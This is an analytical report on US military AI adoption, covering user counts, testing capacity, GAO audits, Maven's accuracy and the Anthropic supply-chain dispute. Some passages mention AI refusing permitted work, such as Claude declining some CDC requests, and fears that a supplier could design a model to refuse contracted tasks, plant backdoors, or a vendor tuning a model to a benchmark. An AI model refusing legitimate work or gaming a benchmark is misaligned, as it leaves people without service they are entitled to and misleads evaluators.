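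The official figures conflict, however. Smith put GenAI.mil itself at just over 1.3 million users, so Michael may have been counting other tools too. In June he said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform at some point and that about half a million seemed to do so nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. That same week, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week. A weekly total cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so the officials must have counted differently, or one of the figures was out of date.

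Michael and Mazol also give different dates for the starting figure of 80,000 users. Michael dated it to December 2025 in one speech, while Mazol dated it to the start of Trump's second term, almost a year earlier.

Mazol's half a million is the most useful of these numbers, and equals one in six of the department's three million staff. The Department of War counted over 1.6 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in the platform's first six months, so average use is light. Even 90 million prompts would be about 56 per user, or roughly two a week. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes early users who liked the platform for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages, and others who doubted it would ever do much more.

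A force can have a million users of an AI tool without any change in how its combat units fight. A user count measures how many people have opened the tool, not whether their work improved, whether they checked the answers, or whether anyone tested the tool properly before they got access.

Usage counts also affect budgets, because under the January strategy future funding decisions will depend mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Usage is far easier to measure, so programme managers will be tempted to concentrate on increasing logins. The prize given to Steckler's squadron shows that an army can reward people for using something that does not help them.

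The department can be slow to field even a chatbot, despite an order to hurry. On 9 February 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Harper dates its arrival to August, more than six months later.

### What a late start can cost

The clearest evidence that delay kills comes from a case that did not involve AI. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American units urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years. He also gives examples of haste that proved fatal. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed the marines who used it. The B-29 bomber went into production before its tests were complete, and more of the aircraft were lost to engine trouble than to the enemy.

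The armoured vehicles are a poor guide to most AI. Everyone knew what the bombs did and how thicker armour would help, so B in the earlier rule was known to be high. With a new AI system, the benefit is usually one of the things the tests are meant to establish. Steckler himself finds that AI has made American airstrikes on Iran faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success.

His best argument for hurrying in peacetime is that a force may have no time to prepare once a major war begins. Armed forces take a long time to absorb even a proven weapon. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently and effectively. Autonomous drones in large numbers would also require new doctrine, new supply lines and, for Chinese parts, substitutes that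 do not yet exist.

The rule can account for this. In the peacetime example, six months of testing loses 12 and avoids an expected loss of 20. Suppose testing also delays units' readiness by six months, there is a one in ten chance of a war starting during that delay, and being unready would then lose 100. The delay adds an expected loss of 10, bringing the total to 22. This is more than the 20 that testing avoids, so it becomes better to field the system at once.

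But this assumes that units cannot start learning to use a system until testing ends, and often they can. Soldiers in the trials get to know the system while testers look for its faults, and staff officers can write doctrine at the same time. If the preparation overlaps fully with the tests, the extra 10 disappears and the tests are worth running.

Steckler's recommendations are consistent with this. He wants more AI specialists in fighting units, ranges where soldiers can practise flying and crashing drones, and anonymous channels for reporting equipment that fails. He would also strengthen testing, and he criticises the department for cutting its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent in 2025. So he and Hegseth both want faster adoption but disagree about which delays to remove.

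### Too early and too slow at once

These cases don't refute Sullivan's charge of haste, because a force can field a system too early and still be slow to absorb it. Replicator had both problems. It delivered too few drones by its deadline, and most were of a type that had struggled against jamming in Ukraine, a weakness Steckler attributes to limits in its initial testing.

Rushing a weapon's development can also delay it. The maker of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, won the contract in 1992, but the system failed tests for years. The company later blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The first THAAD system entered service in 2008.

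Recent evidence of weak safeguards comes from a Government Accountability Office survey of one official on each of ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The answers about monitoring are more worrying, since a careful team should find risks. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the auditors also found that 29 of the Pentagon's 64 planned steps on responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026, Oliverio reports. A department can fall behind on safeguards like this whether its soldiers adopt the tools quickly or slowly.

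Slow adoption gives some protection when AI is fielded too early, because a fault does less harm while few units use the system. This protection is weakest for targeting software. An army needs thousands of trained operators, and enough supplies for them, before drones change how it fights, but a targeting system can affect thousands of strikes even if only a few headquarters use it. Steckler suggests that targeting may be easier to automate than other military work. If so, inertia will slow targeting systems the least, even though their errors can kill the most people.

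## The case that the missing piece is the capacity to test

Steckler wants the US military to adopt AI faster and to test it better. Those aims conflict only if testing has to be slow. Kane and Chaudhry argued in the defence journal War on the Rocks in August 2026 that it is slow mainly because testers, computing power and test methods are scarce. They agree that many of the rules the US Department of Defense has cleared away were "long overdue for removal". But they think removing rules was not enough, because the department did not also build the means to judge the AI it was about to field.

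They describe shortages of skilled staff, computing power, data, evaluation and security approvals, none of which can be fixed quickly. A new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance. Accrediting the department's own computing facilities takes six to eighteen months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. The department's contracts often don't give it the right to train AI on data from its own operations. They argue that the Barrier Removal Board cannot solve these shortages with waivers.

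Under the earlier rule, the force in the wartime example should field the system at once, because six months of testing loses 30 through delay and avoids an expected loss of only 20. If more testers and computers let it run the same trials in three months, the delay loses only 15. Testing is then the better choice, provided the extra capacity costs less than 5. The extra capacity changes the decision by shortening the delay, even though the force is no more cautious and the war is just as urgent.

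### Whether soldiers wait for proof

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that testing speeds up adoption after fielding. Operators refuse to use AI they don't trust, so a model with unknown faults may reach units quickly and then go unused. On this view, a department that shortens its trials to fit the 30-day delivery target defeats its own purpose.

Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) gives an example of lost trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were supervising it both times, but they didn't understand how it worked, partly because of the automation. After the second incident, the US military effectively took Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. Scharre wants the department to adopt AI faster, and blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture for the delay. He also says assurance,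 the work of establishing that a system is reliable and stays under control, will have to catch up.

The Patriot case is good evidence that accidents destroy trust, but it doesn't show that test results create it. The officers in Lushenko's experiment trusted a system more when it was described as highly precise, which a trial can establish. But GenAI.mil gained more than a million users within months, and presumably few of them had read a test report first. People will try a convenient tool that seems unlikely to hurt them. Proof probably matters more to a crew whose lives depend on the system, and for them Kane and Chaudhry's claim is plausible.

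Good testing should sometimes reduce use. If staff officers believe a chatbot because it writes well, a fair trial of it will make them check its answers more often or stop using it for some tasks. Anyone who judges testing only by how much it increases adoption would count that as a failure.

A long trial does not guarantee a good product either. Steckler describes the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that the US Navy ordered in 2012 to meet an urgent request. It flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019, after six years of development and assessment. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. Too little testing was hardly the problem. Steckler advises matching the effort to the system, with years of evaluation for an advanced fighter and quick field trials for an expendable drone.

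### The cut to the testing office

In 1983, the US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the armed services' operational tests of weapons and reports independently on the results. Congress acted after embarrassing failures that included the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the US watchdog group POGO.

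Hegseth's memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) cut the office's staff drastically, to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. It gave officials seven days to notify surplus civilians and end all contractor support, though the office could ask for some of that support back after 60 days. Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and promised savings.

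Accounts of the size of the cut differ because the memo gives no starting figure. The Washington Times (2025) reported a staff of 94 before the cut, with 82 civilians and 12 in uniform. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) instead counted authorised civilian posts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The percentages below are based on those counts.

| What is counted | Before | After | Reduction |
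|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff, as the memo set them | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilian staff only | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Authorised civilian posts, June 2025 | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Authorised civilian posts, January 2026 | 89 | 45 | 49% |

Kane and Chaudhry's "roughly in half" fits the count of all staff. Steckler's figure of nearly 74 per cent fits none of these rows and probably rests on a wider count, as other accounts clearly do. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the GAO's table shows the office having. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, spoke of an 80 per cent loss of manpower and "maybe 250 testers" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The office had only 94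 people, so he was presumably including contractors. The GAO's figures, which are the firmest, show that the office lost two thirds of its authorised civilian posts almost at once and had regained about a quarter of those losses by the following January.

The office's oversight list also shrank by 92 weapons programmes, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, according to the GAO. POGO says 99 were dropped, including the Army's new rifle. The staff cut doesn't explain all of the fall, since the GAO says several factors contributed.

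The remaining staff have more to do, even with a shorter list of programmes. The office had about three programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut, nearly six when it had 30 posts, and just under four once it was back to 45. The officers who assess individual weapons told the GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the department halted a support contract. They fear that troops will receive weapons with faults that nobody has recorded. The GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes.

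Oversight is limited on the middle tier of acquisition, one of the department's faster purchasing routes. The office received $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to oversee more of these programmes, but Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that 15 were on its list in February 2026. Officers told the GAO that the services might use the route to avoid some tests.

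These figures cover weapons in general, so they don't show how many AI systems lost their independent check. So far, the evidence of harm consists of predictions by overworked officials, who have an interest in getting their colleagues back. Kane and Chaudhry also complain that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose AI models. More staff using the old methods wouldn't solve that. The office's last two directors made a similar point in War on the Rocks, calling for a "modernized, tech-augmented test enterprise" as well as experienced people.

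### The audit of responsible AI

The other office that could do the job is the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is even smaller. The GAO's audit of its work, *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), is the source of the earlier figures on the division's seven vacancies and the department's unfinished plan. Oliverio reports that officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

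The ten projects in the audit's survey included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. Those tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The sample was small, and the GAO selected the cases. The officials were also describing their own work, so their answers are a poor measure of how well the systems perform.

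The audit is better evidence of weak coordination. A council meant to settle questions about responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Oliverio reports that officials from four parts of the department told the GAO they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. Six of the ten surveyed said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets.

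ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports the GAO's warning that the missing staff and the fragile council could slow the fielding of AI. The warning supports the capacity argument, but it is a forecast. A project that skips the tenets might reach units sooner, and nobody has published a comparison of how long projects take with and without expert help. The department accepted both of the GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out eight days after the audit appeared, which is too soon to judge its follow-through.

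Trump's June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. They say the Responsible AI Division has taken on this work in practice. The division began writing clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

### Maven's accuracy and the vendors' tests

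Outsiders can learn little about even a long-established system such as Maven. The latest public results Kane and Chaudhry could find are from 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps evaluated it. In those evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

The figures are too old to describe the version of Maven that US commanders used against Iran, which by then also included a language model. The gap may have closed, widened or reversed since 2024. A single percentage also combines errors with very different consequences, such as missing a parked truck and mistaking a school bus for a rocket launcher.

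The comparison also leaves out how people use Maven. An analyst is supposed to check what the software finds, so a commander needs to know how accurate the two are together. Software can also search far more imagery than a person. In a day it might find more real targets than an analyst would, along with many more false ones, and its usefulness would then depend on whether anyone had time to remove the mistakes. The 2024 scores therefore don't prove that the department fielded Maven too early, but they are a reason for someone independent to measure it again.

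The department has no independent system of benchmarks with which to do so, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which people compare models. The department relies heavily on those its vendors provide, an arrangement they call "rent-a-bench". A vendor's score may be perfectly honest and still leave the buyer ignorant of several things:

- whether the tasks resemble military work, with poor images and an enemy trying to deceive the model
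- whether the vendor tuned the model to that benchmark
- whether soldiers notice when the model is wrong
- how it compares with a rival's product that took different tests.

The hospital sepsis tool described earlier had this problem, since it seemed accurate until outsiders checked it on the wards. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of how often language models invent facts. Frontier models did so on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of its short factual questions. Kane and Chaudhry do not name the models, and newer ones may do better. But with a range that wide, a buyer cannot assume a good score on one task will carry over to another.

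Vendors' tests are still useful because the companies know their models best, and a buyer with few engineers would be foolish to ignore their findings. But the government also needs people who can question the results. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), federal officials describe difficulty finding technical experts even to evaluate contractors' proposals. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense increased the number of companies allowed to supply frontier models to its most classified networks from one to eight. Competition may improve the products, but a small staff now has eight companies' claims to check.

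### Testing a model that keeps changing

Traditional testing assumes that the product stays the same, but the makers of frontier models replace or update them every few months. A new version may be better at most tasks but worse at the one a unit relies on it for. If a full evaluation takes six months and a new version appears every three, each version is out of date before testers finish evaluating it.

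Armed forces could instead test continuously. A team would collect several hundred tasks from real work, with answers experts had agreed on, and automatically test each new version of the model on all of them. People would then study the tasks whose results had changed and those where an error could kill someone. Reports from users would supply new tasks. Most of the effort goes into building the collection, so the tenth version should take much less work to check than the first. But continuous testing requires computing power on classified networks and staff who understand both the model and the work. Kane and Chaudhry find both among the resources that are lacking.

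The department's own policies only partly support this way of working. In a separate review of test policy, the GAO compared them with leading practice in product development, in which developers involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, regularly ask users for feedback and use digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers can test. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. The department fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

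Automatic tests catch only the faults that someone thought to look for. If a vendor sees the test tasks, it can train the model to pass them, so some tasks must stay secret. Automatic tests also can't show whether tired officers will accept a bad recommendation. That requires trials with people, which are hard to repeat for every update.

A force could avoid some of this work by keeping a version it has already tested. Its soldiers would miss improvements, perhaps including fixes for known faults, but they would know how their version performs. This will often be a sensible choice for a tool that recommends targets, but the 30-day target encourages officials to adopt new versions instead.

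People who want speed have a strong reply, which is that security approval is slow. Before software can run on a government network, an official must grant it an authority to operate, which certifies that it is secure enough. Kane and Chaudhry report that this can take 12 to 18 months. If a company releases a model every three months, four to six newer ones will exist by the time the first is approved. Soldiers then work with an outdated model, and some will be tempted to use an unapproved public chatbot instead.

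Kane and Chaudhry accept this criticism, and the delay is hard to defend. Congress has written two remedies into law. Continuous authorisation replaces occasional approvals with constant monitoring, and reciprocity lets one service accept another's approval instead of repeating the work. Kane and Chaudhry consider reciprocity largely an aspiration so far.

But a system can pass a security review and still misidentify half its targets. The long wait for approval is a poor reason to waive trials, because the department could cut the wait to a few weeks and still run every accuracy test. It is a good reason to waive duplicate paperwork.

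### How to find out whether capacity is the problem

Officials could record how much of the time between a request for a tool and its routine use is spent waiting for a tester or a computer, running trials, making repairs and waiting for a signature. More testers would shorten the wait for testing, but they would do little for a project held up by signatures and might lengthen one in which they found serious faults. The published figure of 12 to 18 months for security approval does not break the time down this way, so it does not show whether the department should hire more people or remove some steps.

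The cut to DOT&E may provide better evidence, because the office's branches recovered unevenly. According to the GAO, the cyber branch went from ten authorised civilian posts to five and was back to nine by January 2026, while the land-warfare branch went from 19 to four and had regained only one. If testing capacity speeds adoption, land programmes should now take longer to reach routine use than comparable cyber programmes, or more of their faults should come to light after fielding. The comparison has to include faults because a programme that skips its trials will look fast. It would still be rough, because the posts are so few and the equipment is so different, and the services' own test organisations may have made up for some of the loss.

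The claim about trust needs a different test. A service could give the same tool to similar units and randomly choose some of them to receive an independent report on its strengths and faults. Six months later, it could check which units were using the tool and which had caught its mistakes. If the report made no difference to use, the argument that testing speeds adoption would be much weaker, though testing might still be worth doing for safety.

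Kane and Chaudhry report that in July 2026 the US Department of Defense missed its own deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The delay is consistent with their argument that waiving rules is not enough, but its cause is unknown, so it is unclear whether more testers would have prevented it.

Governments also choose their testing capacity. Hegseth decided how many people DOT&E would have, and Zacharias and another former official suspected that a desire to field new weapons motivated the cut. If they are right, the shortage of testers results from the pressure for speed that Sullivan describes. A minister who hires the testers back can still overrule them, much as the V-22's test plan was overridden to meet a deadline. Extra capacity will make much difference only if a bad result can delay a system that senior officials want.

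## Whether research led by industry or by the state leads to haste

A company may also be willing to report bad results about its own system. In the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, told the US Department of Defense that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The department later banned Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic's warning runs against the usual worry about industry-led research, that companies will sell armed forces systems that don't work yet.

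### Who decides, who knows and who pays

In a state-led programme, a ministry decides what it needs and pays for the development. The V-22 and the B-29 were developed this way, although private companies built them. When industry leads, a company develops a product with its investors' money, mostly for civilian customers, and armed forces choose from what is on sale.

| | Industry leads | The state leads |
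|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement | The company builds for its largest market, and the ministry looks for uses | The ministry states a need and pays someone to meet it |
| Who holds the data and test results | The company knows how it trained the product and chooses what to disclose | The ministry can demand access as a condition of funding |
| Who bears the cost of failure | Investors, if the product doesn't sell; soldiers and civilians, if it fails in use | Taxpayers, if the project collapses; soldiers and civilians, if it fails in use |
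| Who can refuse a use | The company, if it can afford to lose the customer | Officials; a scientist who objects can resign |

The first row matters more than it seems to, because a ministry that begins with a product has skipped the question of whether something without AI would do the job. In the third row, a faulty weapon kills the same people under both arrangements.

### What happens when anyone can buy it

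In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) expected commercial research to spread military AI quickly. He argues that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a missile, because one technique has many uses. Software that tags holiday photographs, for example, does much the same task as Project Maven's software did with drone video. If the algorithms that armies want are similar to those that companies sell, many countries will get them at about the same time, much as many countries built up steel and chemical industries in the late nineteenth century. The first country to field a system would then keep its lead only briefly.

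He also set out the opposite possibility, that the most important military uses might have no civilian equivalent, or that the computing power might cost too much for all but the richest states and companies. Rivals would then find military AI hard to copy, early adopters would stay ahead for longer, and a country that failed to adapt would suffer more.

Horowitz was writing about the balance of power, so he doesn't say whether industry-led or state-led research leads to more haste. A short lead should reduce what a force loses by waiting. In the peacetime example used earlier, a system is worth 2 a month and six months of testing loses 12. Suppose half of that value comes from having something the rival lacks, and the rival will buy the same product in two months anyway. The delay then loses only 8, because the system's monthly value halves after two months. But a force may need the system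 more once its enemy has it. If the monthly value instead rises to 3 from the third month, the same delay loses 16. Rapid spread therefore removes the hope of a long lead as a reason to hurry, but strengthens the fear of being the only force without the system.

### Why commerce is a poor guide to war

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that an AI product's success in business is weak evidence of how it will perform in war, even if it has millions of satisfied customers. He argues that AI does well in business because companies collect plentiful data, repeat the same transactions many times and work under laws that most people obey. Wars are rare and confusing, and no law reliably constrains the enemy.

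But Lindsay's main historical example is a state-led project. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which the Reagan administration launched in the 1980s, was meant to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from the panel that advised on its battle-management software and published his reasons. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of an attack, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war.

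Parnas also wrote that military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. The navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. His distinction between systems whose faults soldiers can find and fix and systems that must work the first time still applies, whoever paid for the research.

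A long war weakens Lindsay's point about data. Companies that test drones in Ukraine get plenty of data from real battles against an enemy who adapts. The technology is therefore no longer developed only with data from shopping and advertising, though the battle data may not help much in a different war.

Maaike Verbruggen raised more practical doubts in *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 article in Global Policy. She argued that people overstate how readily civilian AI turns into weapons, because armed forces have to adapt it to their own equipment and conditions, and companies and defence ministries find it awkward to work together. Language models have since reached soldiers far more easily than her argument would suggest, as GenAI.mil shows, because soldiers doing office work need much the same tools as civilian office workers.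 Her doubts hold up better for weapons, such as the small drones that Steckler studied.

The difficulty of adapting civilian AI for military use can delay fielding if the buyer insists on doing the work properly, or lead to haste if the buyer thinks the product is nearly ready and skips that work.

### The case against the companies

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI developers of changing the meaning of "safety". Engineers of nuclear plants and other dangerous systems agree in advance how much risk is tolerable, then must produce evidence that the system stays below that level. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced this practice with vaguer methods and terms of their own, a change the two writers call "safety revisionism". They argue that talk of an arms race and of speculative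 threats to humanity's existence then makes a weak standard seem acceptable for military use.

This argument has some merit. When Hegseth asked officials to accept "imperfect alignment", he gave no failure rate that would be too high. An aircraft engineer who asked for approval on those terms would be unlikely to get it. But the older engineering methods don't transfer neatly to machine learning. Khlaaf and West make a stronger case when they ask for a threshold than when they imply that everyone already knows how to show that a language model meets it. A ministry can set a threshold whatever its supplier prefers, and if it doesn't, it is partly to blame.

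In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that venture capital investors bring their own habits into defence. Venture funds expect most of their investments to fail and a few to grow enormously, so they push companies to expand before rivals do. A defence start-up under this pressure has to win large orders quickly, and one way is to persuade governments that war is close, established suppliers are obsolete and the purchasing rules are themselves dangerous.

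Investment in defence technology rose from about $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025, though these totals depend on which companies count as defence companies. Investment on this scale gives investors a strong interest in early sales, but it does not show that the products are bad. Private money can also pay for tests that a ministry would not have funded, and a company with a large stake in future orders has reason to avoid a scandal.

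The department's mid-2025 contracts with four large AI companies fit Schwarz's account less well. Each was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's ran for two years. A contract of that size could decide whether a start-up with one customer survives, but it was a small part of these four companies' business, so they had less need to promise whatever the department wanted.

### Google leaves Maven

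Google was the first to show that a large company could refuse military AI work. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against its work on Project Maven. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Other contractors took over, and Maven continued. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, signed one of the $200 million contracts a few months later and supplied the first model on GenAI.mil. The department therefore lost a supplier for some years because of the refusal, but it kept the system. The employees also objected to the business of war as such. They would have objected just as much to software that identified every truck correctly, so their protest is a poor check on premature fielding.

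### Anthropic and the "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic's dispute is more relevant to this question, because one of the company's objections was that the product wasn't ready. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested.

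American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had never permitted mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these terms as a security risk when it cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, or when it signed the 2025 contract.

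In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 then made the demand official policy by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

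Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He told Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake might do, which is a claim about p0. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes possible things that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, although he also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Improving the model might remove the objection to weapons, but it would leave most of the objection to surveillance in place.

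The department's case was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. Michael later told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, an arrangement no commander could work under. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its terms of use.

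Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, but gave the department six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation. Congress had written the law he cited to guard against sabotage by adversaries.

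### Two courts, two answers

The department had issued its designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In March, Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction in California that restored the earlier position but left the department free to change suppliers. In August she went further, ruling that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its own model. In his risk memo, Michael had warned of hidden backdoors and said that the company might alter the model mid-operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model after delivering it.

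In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to do work the contract allowed. It accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said that the law depends on what a supplier does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation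 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

As a result, MeriTalk reports, the department can exclude Anthropic from its contracts. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, though they may use it elsewhere. Other government agencies can still buy Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

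Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That ban is much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms.

### Whether the refusal slowed anything

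Anthropic's limits probably did not slow the department much. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing these written limits and could not see what the department did with Claude. The department could also buy from other companies, several of which had clearance for its most classified networks by May. It kept using Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker.

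The case also does not show that the department was about to field an unready autonomous weapon. Parnell denied any such plan, and Lin's account of the facts does not describe one. The department wanted the freedom to decide later.

The clause matters more than the quarrel because a lawful use can still be a bad idea if the model isn't good enough, and the law of war is poorly suited to identifying such cases. Anthropic's terms cover uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". A contract that permits any lawful use removes the supplier's right to hold the buyer to such a warning. Companies may still give it, but those that saw what happened to Anthropic have a reason to keep quiet. This is the most worrying effect of the affair, and it will be hard to detect because there is no public record of warnings that suppliers decide not to give.

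The department reasonably replies that soldiers can't rely on a tool that may refuse an order, and that a supplier that restricts a tool for good reasons may later do so for bad ones. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for a think tank that backs the department, stresses the uncertainty that commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A refusal at the wrong moment, in a hospital or a headquarters, is a failure like any other. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

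But testers can look for this failure. Claude does not change after delivery. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the department and its cloud contractors test each new model before approving it for operations. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Competent testers should find most of the tasks that a model refuses and many of those it gets wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges called the model unpredictable and a "black box" at the hearing in May. They had a fair point, but the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The judges' worry is therefore a reason to test every supplier's product, and changing the supplier would not address it.

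The ban may itself have caused some haste. In March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Security approval usually takes much longer, so offices that depended on Claude had to switch to something already approved, get a replacement approved much faster than usual, or do without. Offices that chose a replacement had little time to find out whether it did the job as well.

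### China's suppliers

If private companies caused the haste, a state that directs its own research should be more careful. China is the obvious comparison, but an imperfect one, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) also buys a good deal of its AI from private companies.

Most of what outsiders know about who supplies AI to China's military comes from published purchasing records. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. It found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many of them young, rather than the old state-owned arms makers. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used nearly 3,000 contract notices from 2023 and 2024. It found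 that state-owned groups were still among the leading suppliers, but private firms and civilian universities also won many contracts. The Chinese government encourages their involvement under a policy it calls military-civil fusion.

So in China, industry does much of the work and the state sets the direction. China differs from the United States mainly in the last row of the table. A Chinese company that publicly turned down the PLA and then sued the defence ministry would take a far greater risk than Anthropic did, and there is no well-known case of one trying.

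It is unknown whether state direction has made the PLA more cautious. Contract notices record what an army bought but not how it tested the purchase, and the PLA keeps many of its purchases secret. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defence experts concerned about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. Their concerns closely resemble those of American experts. But in either country, experts who publish such concerns may have no influence on the officials who approve the systems.

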